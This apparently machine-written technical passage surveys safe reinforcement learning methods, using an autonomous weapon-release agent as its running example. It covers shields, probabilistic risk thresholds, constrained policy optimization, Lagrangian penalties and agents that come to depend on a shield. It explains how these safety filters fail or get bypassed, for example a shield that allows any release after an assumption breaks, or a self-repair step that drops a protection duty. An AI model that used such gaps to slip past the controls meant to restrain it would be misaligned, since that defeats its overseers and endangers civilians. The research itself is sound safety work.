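
$$G\big(\text{release} \rightarrow (\text{id} \wedge Y\,\text{id} \wedge \neg\text{warn} \wedge X\neg\text{warn} \wedge XX\neg\text{warn})\big)$$

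The automaton needs four states besides the error state.

| State | What leads to the error state |
|---|---|
| No identification at the previous step | Any release |
| Identification at the previous step | A release without a second identification, or during a warning |
| Weapon in flight, two steps left | A warning |
| Weapon in flight, one step left | A warning |

If the abstraction allows a warning at any step, the first round deletes both flight states, because the environment can produce a warning there and the agent has no action that helps. The two states before release remain, since the agent can always hold fire, and the second round deletes nothing. Every release leads to a deleted state, so the shield, though correct and least restrictive, never lets the agent fire, even after ten clean identifications in a row.

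A longer flight would not solve the problem. If the operator could abort a weapon at any time before its last two steps, the shield would allow the launch and then abort every weapon at the last opportunity.

Somebody has to accept some risk unless the engineers can add an assumption to the abstraction. If the sensors cover an area so wide that nothing outside it could reach the target within two steps, a clear reading may rule out a warning before impact. With that assumption, both flight states join the winning region, and the shield allows a release after two identifications and a clear reading.

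### Accepting a small risk

A probabilistic shield replaces the hostile environment with estimated probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes it now and behaves as safely as possible from then on:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V_{\min}(s')$$

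Here P is the probability that state s′ follows, and V_min(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from there. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. If every action's risk exceeds it, the shield allows the least risky action.

Suppose a warning appears with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of what happened before. The risk of a release is then 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or 1.99%. The risk of holding fire is zero, because the agent can do so indefinitely. A threshold of 1% therefore forbids every release, and a threshold of 5% permits any release after two identifications and a clear reading.

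Pranger and Könighofer tested thresholds in two small grid worlds, with five training runs per setting. In one, the agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava and slipped with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, it earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times, as expected from a shield that tolerates some risk. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the other, an adversary patrolled the area. The shield had a threshold of zero and was designed for the adversary's worst-case moves. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the adversary kept catching the unshielded agent. The tool lists every state explicitly, which for now restricts it to small problems.

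A threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risk adds up over a campaign. After 100 releases at 1.99% each, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9801¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, proved a general version of this. If the shield allows only actions with a risk of at most λ, the probability of a violation within n steps is at most

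$$1-(1-\lambda)^n$$

provided that the agent starts in a safe state, always perceives the true state and never runs out of allowed actions. For a threshold of 5% and 100 steps, the bound is 99.4%, which is hardly a guarantee at all. To keep the total risk of 100 releases below 5%, the risk of each would have to be about 0.05%, almost forty times lower than in the example.

Some designs set the threshold relative to the safest available action, as Könighofer and colleagues did. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that shields of this type can allow a series of individually acceptable actions whose total risk exceeds what the designers wanted. In the release example, a relative threshold can also be too strict. If the shield allows only actions whose risk is at most some multiple of the lowest available risk, it forbids every release,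 because holding fire has zero risk and any multiple of zero is zero.

Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can cap the total risk and otherwise leave the agent alone if it bases its decisions only on the agent's past and current choice. Their counterexample can be restated as a mission that takes the agent to one of two villages with equal probability. In each village the agent can make a strike that is certain to break the rule, and the total risk may not exceed an illustrative limit of 50%. A policy that strikes in only one of the villages stays within the limit, but a policy that strikes in both has a risk of 100%. When the agent proposes a strike in one village, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. If the shield allows the strike in both villages, the policy that strikes in both exceeds the limit, and if it blocks either strike, it interferes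 with an acceptable policy.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a shield that carries a violation budget through the run and requires the agent to declare, at each step, how it divides the remaining budget among the situations that may follow. This declaration supplies the information about the other village. If a targeting agent starts with a budget of 5%, a first release leaves 3.07% when no warning follows, and a second leaves 1.10%. A third release at 1.99% would exceed what remains. But because the budget applies to the average over the agent's own random choices, the shield would still allow a policy that makes the third release with a probability of about 55%. A commander would find it hard to defend a strike that depended on a random draw, so a military version would probably need to exclude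 such policies.

Engineers also have to estimate the probabilities. If they recorded 10 warnings in 1,000 steps, their best estimate is 1%, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends to about 1.8%, which would raise the risk per release to 3.6%. With a threshold of 3%, the shield would permit release under the best estimate but forbid it under the upper bound. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build the shield for the worst probabilities in a range, so that the safety guarantee holds with a stated confidence. In their experiments, shields built on single best estimates sometimes violated the safety requirement. Even using a range assumes that future warnings will occur about as often as past ones. An enemy who deliberately parks launchers beside hospitals changes that rate, and if engineers model the enemy as an opponent in the game, the shield again never allows a release.

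### When perception errs

The rule in the release example relies on identifications and warnings produced by a classifier. Requiring two identifications helps if the errors are independent. If the classifier mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in 1% of images, the chance of two independent mistakes in a row is 0.01%. But two images taken a second apart have the same angle, light and dust, so a second error is much more likely after the first, and the true figure could be close to 1%.

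Scarbro and colleagues deal with perception errors by having the classifier give several answers when it is unsure. They use conformal prediction, which tests the classifier on images with known labels and uses the results to set a cut-off. For a new image, the classifier returns every label that passes the cut-off, giving a set that contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it would be safe for every label in the set. If an image might show a troop carrier or a bus, the targeting agent could fire only if it were also allowed to fire on a bus.

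They tested this in a simulation of an aircraft steering along a taxiway by camera, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. The classifier assigned the robot to one of 15 combinations of position and heading, using a dataset of 5,500 images. From the classifier's measured errors, the researchers calculated the outcomes of runs of up to 30 steps. Raising the chosen probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. It also made the sets larger, so there was more often no action that was safe for every label, which ended the run. At 95% the aircraft seldom got stuck and completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that relied on a single label, but at the higher settings it completed fewer.

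The 95% figure applies only to new images drawn from the same distribution as the test images, but a shield changes where the agent goes and therefore what it sees. Scarbro and colleagues left proving a guarantee under imperfect perception, whether for single actions or for whole runs, to future work. In war, an enemy can also use camouflage to produce images unlike any in the test set.

### When an assumption breaks

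A shield built exactly as Alshiekh and colleagues describe stops blocking anything once the surroundings do something that the abstraction rules out. The construction then counts the game as won for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, and every later action keeps the game won. Suppose the engineers assumed that a clear reading rules out a warning for two steps, but a motorcycle arrives faster than they thought possible and triggers a warning during the flight. The shield would then permit any later release, with or without an identification. Engineers can prevent this by making the system hold fire whenever it observes something that the model excludes.

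Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that repairs its own specification. One of their test cases is a mine pump that has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both requirements.

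Their system detects the broken assumption, pauses the agent and weakens the assumption until it fits what happened. It then checks whether any controller could still fulfil all the duties. If none could, it weakens a duty as well, and computes a new shield. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping at high water only when there is no methane.

The researchers trained agents while the assumption held and tested them after it broke, with ten training runs for each method. In the test, agents with fixed shields had a success rate of 0%, and agents with the self-repairing shield had 100%. Two constrained-training methods, which had kept the rules throughout training, had 1%. In a second test, on *Seaquest*, oxygen ran out faster than assumed. The fixed shield built from the original specification failed again. The constrained-training agents kept the oxygen rule, but they played very cautiously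 and scored low.

Success in these tests means that the agent kept the repaired rule. Software had decided which duty should give way, and its choice is sensible for a mine pump. For a weapon, a similar repair might drop the protected-object condition because the agent could not otherwise complete its mission. A self-repairing shield for weapons would need a restriction like Arkin's two-key rule. For example, the software could be allowed to revise its assumptions about the world but required to hold fire until authorised people approve any change to a duty.

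### The exact guarantee

For the original, non-probabilistic shield, the theorem covers every policy, trained or untrained, and has the form of a conditional:

$$\text{labels and executed actions fit the abstraction} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{labels and executed actions satisfy the rule}$$

If the theorem's left side holds throughout a run, no violation occurs at any step. This guarantee covers only executed actions. A policy could propose a forbidden release at every step and the theorem would still hold, so a clean record with the shield on is no evidence of how the policy would behave without it. The theorem also does not involve the reward, so the shield blocks the same actions whether the mission's objective is sensible or badly mistaken.

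Both sides of the conditional refer to labels. In the release example, given the added assumption about sensor coverage, the theorem rules out a warning between release and impact. If the sensors never detect a person behind a wall, there is no warning, so a strike that kills that person satisfies the rule.

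## Constrained policy optimization: keeping average violations within a budget

A synthesised shield prevents every violation that its model can predict. Constrained training limits only the average violations, and the trained policy runs without a shield.

Researchers usually state the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which every step produces a cost as well as a reward. The expected total cost of a policy π has the same form as its expected return:

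$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, C(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here C is the cost of one step. Training then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where d is the cost budget. If there are several rules, each can have its own cost and its own budget.

Discounting applies to the cost as well as the reward, so a policy can reduce its discounted cost by breaking the rule later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 100 steps into an episode counts as 0.37 of a violation, and one 500 steps in counts as less than 0.01. Designers who want every violation to count equally have to constrain the undiscounted total.

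### Budgets for the four-option example

Suppose strike A counts as one violation and the other options count as none. The budget is then the highest permitted probability of launching A. With a budget of 5%, the best policy launches A 5% of the time and B the rest, for an expected return of 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.1. With a budget of zero, it always launches B, for a return of 8.

The designers might instead use estimated harm as the cost and set the budget at 2, well below the rule's cap of 5 for any single strike. Replacing C with A adds 3 points of reward and 5.5 units of harm, or 0.55 points per unit. Replacing C with B adds 1 point and 4.4 units, or only 0.23 points per unit. The best policy therefore mixes A and C and never uses B. If p is the probability of A, the budget requires

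$$6p + 0.5(1-p) \le 2$$

which gives p ≈ 0.27. The agent launches the forbidden strike in over a quarter of episodes, and the constraint holds exactly.

| Budget | Best policy | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden strikes | 100% B | 8 |
| Forbidden strikes in at most 5% of episodes | 5% A, 95% B | 8.1 |
| Average harm of at most 2 | 27% A, 73% C | 7.8 |
| Average harm of at most 5 | 82% A, 18% C | 9.5 |

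The last row applies the rule's number to the average instead of to each strike. To exclude A altogether, the designers would have to lower the average-harm budget to 0.5.

The mixed policies depend on a random draw in every episode. When deployed, Gaudet and colleagues' missile agent instead always output its most probable assignment. If the policies here did the same, the one trained with the 5% budget would always launch B and never break the rule. But the one trained with an average-harm budget of 5 would always launch A, causing an average harm of 6 and exceeding the budget enforced in training.

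### One update of Constrained Policy Optimization

With four options and known costs, you can work out the best policy by hand, but a neural network has to approach it gradually and may go far over budget on the way. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proposed an algorithm, CPO, that tries to keep the policy close to its budget throughout training. They described it as the first general-purpose method of this kind that works with neural networks.

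Each update begins by running the current policy, π_k, and recording what happens. From these records the algorithm estimates the *advantage* of each action, A(s, a), which is the extra return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then goes back to its current policy. It estimates a cost advantage, A_C(s, a), in the same way. Then it looks for the new policy that solves

$$\begin{aligned}
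\max_{\pi}\;\; & \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\left[A(s,a)\right] \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\left[A_C(s,a)\right] \le d \\
& \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines evaluate the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visited. The new policy would visit somewhat different states, but no records of those exist yet. These estimates of return and cost, called *surrogates*, are accurate only while the two policies behave alike, so the last line limits how far the action probabilities may move. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged here over states. The step size is δ. The policies within this limit form the *trust region*.

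Solving the problem exactly would take too long for a large network. The algorithm instead approximates the reward and cost as linear functions of the network's weights and the divergence as a quadratic one, and solves that simpler problem. It then checks the result against the recorded data and shortens the step until the estimated cost fits the budget.

An error can leave the policy so far over budget that no policy in the trust region satisfies the constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and moves in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.

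In the four-option example, the untrained policy launches A 25% of the time, but the budget is 5%. With a step size of 0.01, one update can lower that probability only to about 19%, so training starts with recovery steps. These raise the probabilities of the other three options, including holding fire, in equal proportion, and the expected return falls from 6.25 to about 5.25. After about four steps, the probability of A is close to 5%. Ordinary updates can then shift probability from C and holding fire to B until the policy launches A 5% of the time and B 95% of the time.

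### How much the cost bound promises

Achiam and colleagues proved that after an update the true expected cost is at most

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε_C comes from averaging the cost advantage over the new policy's actions in each state and taking the largest absolute value across all states. The second term covers the error from using the old policy's states. The proof first shows that the distribution of visited states shifts by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average change in the action probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that change to √(δ/2). Multiplying the two together, and then by ε_C/(1 − γ), gives the term in the bound.

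With a discount factor of 0.99, a step size of 0.01 and ε_C equal to 1, the term is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. But if each step costs 0 or 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, even for a policy that breaks the rule at every step, so the bound excludes nothing. The original experiments used a discount factor of 0.995, which raises the term to about 5,600 against a maximum possible cost of 200.

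A smaller step size δ would lower the bound on the excess, but with ε_C still at 1, δ would have to be about five billionths to bring the bound down to 1. In practice ε_C also shrinks as steps get smaller, so the true excess may be far below the bound. But to rely on this, engineers would need to know ε_C, which is a maximum over all states, and they can't check every state in a large problem.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably keeps every policy within budget if the first one is. It penalises changes to the policy so heavily that, with discount factors close to 1, the policy would hardly change during training. They chose the trust region because it permits larger steps. To add a safety margin, most of their experiments constrained the sum of the original cost and a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

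The excess term disappears when each episode has one decision, because the agent's action can't affect which states it sees later. This is true of the strike example and the missile agent, where the only remaining errors would come from sampling and the straight-line approximation. An aircraft that searches, approaches and attacks makes many decisions, so the term applies in full.

### Penalties that adjust during training

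A simpler way to train under a budget is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. In the strike example, a penalty of 1.9 leaves A worth 8.1, so training favours A, but a penalty of 2.1 leaves A worth 7.9, so training favours B. No fixed penalty makes the 5%/95% mix better than both A and B, and the designers would need to know in advance that the preference switches at a penalty of 2.

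Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. They take their name from the Lagrangian function

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right)$$

where λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The policy changes to increase this function, while the penalty follows

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\right)$$

so that it rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. The learning rate α sets how fast the penalty reacts. CPO, by contrast, calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update.

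In this example, the penalty starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, the budget is 5% and, for simplicity, the policy adapts completely to each new penalty. At first the agent always launches A, so its cost is 1 and the penalty rises by 0.095 per round. After 22 rounds the penalty passes 2 and the policy switches to B, which brings the cost to zero. The penalty then falls by only 0.005 per round, so it takes 19 rounds to drop below 2. The policy then switches back to A for one round, and the cycle repeats.

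Over each cycle of 20 rounds the agent launches A 5% of the time, exactly as the budget allows, but each round's policy launches A either always or never. If training stopped in the wrong round, the military would field a policy that always launches the forbidden strike. Real algorithms change the policy gradually, which makes the swings smaller, but the theory still guarantees only that the policy satisfies the constraint once training has converged. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing Lagrangian methods with a hard safety filter, because the policy may break the constraint while the penalty is still adapting.

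### How violations cancel in averages

In that 20-round cycle, one policy exceeds the budget by 0.95 and the other nineteen fall short of it by 0.05 each, so the differences add up to zero. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, call this the weak measure of violation. They object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by being overly safe on other trips. Their preferred measure, strong violation, counts only the excess:

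$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\left(0,\; J_C(\pi_t) - d\right)$$

By this measure each cycle adds 0.95. Stradi and colleagues designed an algorithm whose strong violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes produce about ten times as much violation. The average violation per episode shrinks towards zero, though the total has no upper limit.

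Strong violation still averages each policy's cost over its episodes. The policy that launches A 5% of the time breaks the rule in one episode out of 20, but its strong violation is zero because its expected cost equals the budget.

Averages also hide how violations cluster. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise expected cost because it treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose also measuring the longest unbroken run of costly steps, which distinguishes 20 brief entries into a forbidden zone from a single stay of 20 steps.

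### What zero-violation algorithms assume

Some constrained-training algorithms come with a proof of zero violation. The algorithm in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) starts from a policy that the designers already know to be strictly safe, meaning its expected cost is below the budget. The agent follows this policy until it has enough data to consider alternatives. It then picks the most promising policy among those whose cost is within budget even when estimated pessimistically. With a probability that the designers can set as high as they like, every policy used during learning stays within budget.

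"Zero violation" here means the *expected* cost never exceeds the budget. In the strike example, holding fire is strictly safe, with a cost of zero against a budget of 5%. After holding fire for a while, the agent can try a strike it knows nothing about, with a probability so low that the budget would hold even if the strike always broke the rule. The agent may therefore launch A a few times, and this still counts as zero violation in the proof.

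The method also cannot work with a budget of zero, because no policy has an expected cost below that. Tightening the budget raises the bound on reward lost during learning, because the bound's leading term is divided by the gap between the budget and the safe policy's expected cost. If the safe policy is to hold fire, and this has zero cost, cutting the budget from 5% to 0.5% makes that term ten times as large. The algorithm also keeps separate counts for every combination of state and action, which is impossible for an agent that takes camera images as input. If the designers know that a strictly safe policy exists but don't have one, Liu and colleagues can guarantee only that the total excess cost stays finite.

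### Violations in simulated robots

The experiments in the 2017 paper used three simulated bodies: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In one task, the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost outside a narrower safe zone. In the other, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in every case, and in the two simplest tasks it tracked the limit almost exactly. This is expected, because the optimisation should produce a policy that uses up its budget whenever violations earn reward.

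A Lagrangian method usually ended within budget but was less steady during training. The ant trained this way kept its violations roughly within budget until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its violations then rose sharply before the penalty had increased enough to curb them. Fixed penalties worked less well, since the ant committed a very large number of violations with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

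Later tests were less favourable to CPO. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided a standard set of simulated robot tasks, and *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained training as the standard way to study safe learning. According to *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), CPO exceeded its budget in all four test tasks because of approximation errors, as Ray and colleagues had reported earlier. Even an agent that stayed within budget could commit some violations. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021), for example, set the limit at a total cost of 25 per episode in every Safety Gym task. In one of those tasks, even an agent trained only to reduce cost failed to become safe, so some failures were not due to the algorithm.

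CPO did better on a simulated manipulation task in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023). Both during and after training, it broke the constraint less often than two unconstrained agents, one of which had a fixed penalty. CPO learned more slowly, but all the agents ended with success rates of at least 95%.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares CPO directly with shielded training and presents a theorem about the policies that such shields produce. The experiments use a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task the car drives to a target without hitting pillars or the surrounding wall, and in the Circle task it drives fast around a circle inside a wall. The experiments counted violations over the first 100,000 training steps in Goal and 150,000 in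 Circle, with five runs per method.

| Method | Violations in Goal | Violations in Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Shield that simulates each proposed action | None | None |
| Shield that relies on a learned safety estimate | Fewer than both unshielded methods | Fewer than both unshielded methods |
| No shield; a violation ends the episode | Second most | Most |
| CPO | Most | Second most |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages CPO. It learns more slowly than the algorithm behind the other three methods, so the count covers a period when its training was far from finished. Its network was also smaller, with 64 units per layer against 256. The shields relied on a fallback policy that had already trained for two million simulated steps, and the count leaves out any violations in that phase. The shield that had no violations also needed a simulator that could predict the result of every action.

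A targeting agent would do most of its learning in simulation, where a forbidden strike harms nobody, so violations during training matter less than they do for a robot that learns in the real world. The more relevant figure is how often the finished policy breaks the rule. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports that, with a newer constrained method, fewer than 0.5% of episodes violated the constraint on two of four robot tasks, with returns close to the best of the methods compared. That rate is low for a robot, but a weapon with a 0.5% rate would violate its constraint in about five of every 1,000 missions.

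Setting the budget close to zero would reduce violations but make learning harder. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that CPO and a Lagrangian method seemed to struggle with small budgets, so its experiments raised the budget to 0.5. Even then, both methods failed to converge within a million steps in four of six small test environments. In the other two, CPO found the best policy, though much more slowly than a shielded agent, and the Lagrangian method failed again, probably because its penalty adapted too slowly.

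### Patients unlike the training patient

Meeting a violation budget in training does not guarantee meeting it under other conditions. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested this on simulated diabetes patients in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, and its main measure of success is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They trained policies with eight constrained algorithms, including CPO and several Lagrangian methods, for three forms of diabetes and three age groups. They trained each policy on a single patient, then tested it on patients with different insulin sensitivity and absorption rates, which the agent cannot observe directly.

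Seven of the eight algorithms met the targets of more than 80% of time in range and a clinical risk score below 5 on the training patients. All seven missed both targets on new patients, where their time in range dropped by 8 to 13 percentage points. CPO's time in range, for example, fell from 87% to 77%. The eighth algorithm kept patients in range less than 40% of the time in both groups.

Training on one patient is a severe test, and a wider range of patients would probably have narrowed the gap. The results are also clinical measures, which correlate with the cost used in training but don't directly measure whether the policy exceeded its budget. Still, the mechanism would be the same in a weapon. Suppose an agent trained with a budget of zero learns to launch strike B, and then more people move into the area, raising B's estimated harm from 4.9 to 5.4. If the policy doesn't receive that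 estimate as an input, it keeps launching B and breaks the rule every time. A shield that reads the current estimate would block the strike.

Kwon and colleagues added such a check to the trained policies, only at deployment. It predicts each patient's glucose for the candidate actions and makes risky ones less probable, but usually doesn't veto them. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, it raised CPO's time in range by 14 percentage points, to 95%. CPO gained about 5 points in each of the other two forms of diabetes, and some algorithms gained almost nothing.

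A simpler veto with fixed glucose thresholds often gave worse results than no veto. It responded to high glucose with large insulin doses, which pushed glucose too low. It then recommended food, and glucose rose again. The policies had never trained with either veto.

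## Do trained agents come to depend on the shield?

The diabetes policies were trained without a veto, and some did worse when one was added. One remedy is to keep the shield on during training, so that the policy learns what happens after an override. But a policy that has always had a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions without it. A policy *depends on the shield* if it is safe or successful only while the shield is active. Researchers test for this by running the same trained policy with the shield on and then off.

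The four-option agent can become dependent in this way if a corrective shield replaces strike A with strike B, because proposing either then earns the same reward. On average across training runs, the agent ends up proposing each about half the time, but in a single run it can by chance end up proposing one much more often than the other.

This agent always launches B when the shield is on, for a return of 8. When the shield is off, it launches A half the time, which breaks the rule in half of its episodes and raises its return to 9. Return alone would make the agent look better without the shield, so a test for dependence also has to count violations.

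### Five ways to train 880 agents

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to measure how often agents come to depend on a shield. The four researchers came from Vanderbilt University, Parallax and the Air Force Research Laboratory. They had found that published comparisons often favoured the safe method, for instance by tuning only that method's settings, and that most of the claimed gains disappeared once they corrected for this. So they trained ten agents for every combination of task, shield, algorithm and training set-up, each with a different random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a training run.

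In the simplest task, the agent had to keep a pendulum upright for 200 steps. In the other two, it had to dock a small spacecraft with a larger one, in two or three dimensions. The craft started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. Arriving faster counted as a crash. The shield enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres, so the agent had to slow to below 0.2 itself.

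The shields differed in how they recognised an unsafe action and how they responded to it. An *explicit* shield checks whether the proposed action would take the system outside a safe region that engineers worked out beforehand. An *implicit* shield simulates a backup controller taking over after the proposed action and checks that the system stays safe. Either kind can respond to an unsafe action by handing control to the backup controller, which engineers call a simplex design, or by making the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. The researchers used all four combinations for docking, but only an implicit simplex shield for the pendulum.

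The training set-ups differed in which action went into the learning record and in what the agent lost points for.

| Set-up | Shield during training | Action in the record | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Off | Proposed | None |
| Punished violations | Off | Proposed | For breaking a constraint |
| Unpunished shield | On | Proposed | None |
| Punished overrides | On | Proposed | For each override |
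| Corrected action | On | Executed | None |

In the third and fourth set-ups, the agent in effect learns to attribute the result to the action it proposed, even when the shield executed a different one. In the last set-up, the record contains only the actions the shield allowed, as though the agent had chosen them. The plain agent has no shield and no penalty for speeding, so it has little reason to keep to the limit.

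### Results with the shield on and off

After training, each agent attempted its task 100 times, with the shield and without it. The main results are for agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that updates a policy using only that policy's own recent actions. On the pendulum, agents trained with a shield but no punishment and agents punished for overrides succeeded every time, with or without the shield, so they showed no dependence on it. In two-dimensional docking, the result varied with the type of shield.

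| Shield | Overrides punished? | Success, shield on | Success, shield off | Steps over the limit per run, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, backup controller | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Explicit, backup controller | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Implicit, backup controller | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Implicit, backup controller | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Explicit, smallest correction | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
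| Explicit, smallest correction | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Implicit, smallest correction | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Implicit, smallest correction | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

With three of the four shields, unpunished agents docked far less often once the shield was off. In the first row, success hardly changed without the shield, but the craft exceeded the speed limit in about two thirds of its steps, so counting only successful dockings would have missed those agents' dependence on the shield.

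Punishing overrides narrowed the gap in success in each of those three cases, but it reduced speeding with only one shield. The penalty may have been too small. An agent lost 0.001 points for each override and at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit, and it gained 1 for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work.

In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with the implicit backup-controller shield and penalized when it overrode them succeeded in 89% of runs with the shield and 92% without it. Agents trained with the same shield but no penalty succeeded in 50% and 44%, so they did poorly either way. The implicit smallest-correction shield was itself faulty or far too strict. It intervened at practically every step in three dimensions, and agents trained without a shield but penalized for violations docked in 3% of runs with it and 80% without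 it.

Recording the corrected action worked badly with PPO. These agents almost never docked, and on the pendulum task they became clearly dependent on the shield. They completed all 200 steps with the shield, which overrode them about 28 times per run, but lasted 65 steps on average without it.

The researchers repeated the experiments with SAC, an algorithm that also learns from older records, and concluded that dependence was less common with SAC. The docking runs are weak evidence for this, because SAC agents seldom docked under any set-up. The reward values had been chosen for PPO.

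### What "sometimes" means

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that agents "sometimes" learn to depend on the shield. In their view, training with a shield always carries this risk, and the random seed determines whether a particular agent becomes dependent. They cited the large standard deviations as evidence that agents in the same batch differed.

Those deviations can't show this for the success rates. A yes-or-no result that averages 0.34 has a standard deviation of 0.47 whether every agent docks in a third of its runs or a third of the agents dock every time. The full results contain better evidence that chance matters. The study includes four batches of ten plain agents, all trained and tested without a shield, so the batches should differ only by chance. Their success rates in two-dimensional docking were 20%, 27%, 37% and 47%.

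Part of what looks like learned dependence on the shield may simply be a failure to learn braking, which the shield conceals when it is on. In the batch tested with the implicit backup-controller shield, plain agents trained without any shield docked in 73% of runs with it and 27% without it. That gap is nearly as wide as the one for the unpunished agents that had trained with it (92% and 34%). The two problems are equally bad for anyone deploying the policy, but they suggest different remedies, since taking the shield out of training would not have taught the shield-trained agents to slow down.

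Agents did learn from being punished for violations. In the same batch, agents that trained without a shield and lost points for speeding docked in 91% of runs with the shield and 93% without it. Without it, they exceeded the speed limit for about one step per run. Across all the experiments, Hamilton and colleagues found this set-up the most effective. Training with a shield and punishing agents when it overrode them came second, and was the better choice when training itself has to be safe. This ranking is based on performance without the shield, and the order can change if a shield will always be present. In two-dimensional docking, the highest success rates with a shield came from agents that had not been punished.

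A targeting agent that learns in simulation needs a shield during training less than a robot that learns in the real world does. It is unknown whether the ranking would carry over to target selection. Unlike a speed limit, which depends on a few numbers that the agent observes exactly, a rule about protected sites depends on labels that may be wrong.

### Oscillation in a filtered drone

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared a shield added only at deployment with one used during training, on a small quadcopter, the Crazyflie 2.0. In simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. The shield planned 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead and made the smallest correction that left the drone a safe way to continue.

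A policy trained without this shield keeps heading for the forbidden parts of the path. The shield corrects it, the policy heads for them again at the next step, and the drone jerks back and forth near the boundary. Control engineers call this *chattering*. The researchers measured it by how sharply the motor commands changed over a flight.

To discourage overrides, they subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew with the square of the correction:

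$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2$$

where α is the weight of the penalty. A slight correction costs almost nothing, while a large one can cost more than the step earns. The policies with a shield in the loop also started every training episode from a state that the shield could keep safe. Returns below leave out all penalties and have a theoretical maximum of 250.

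| Training | Return, shield on | Return, shield off | Command changes, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No shield, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Shield in the loop, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
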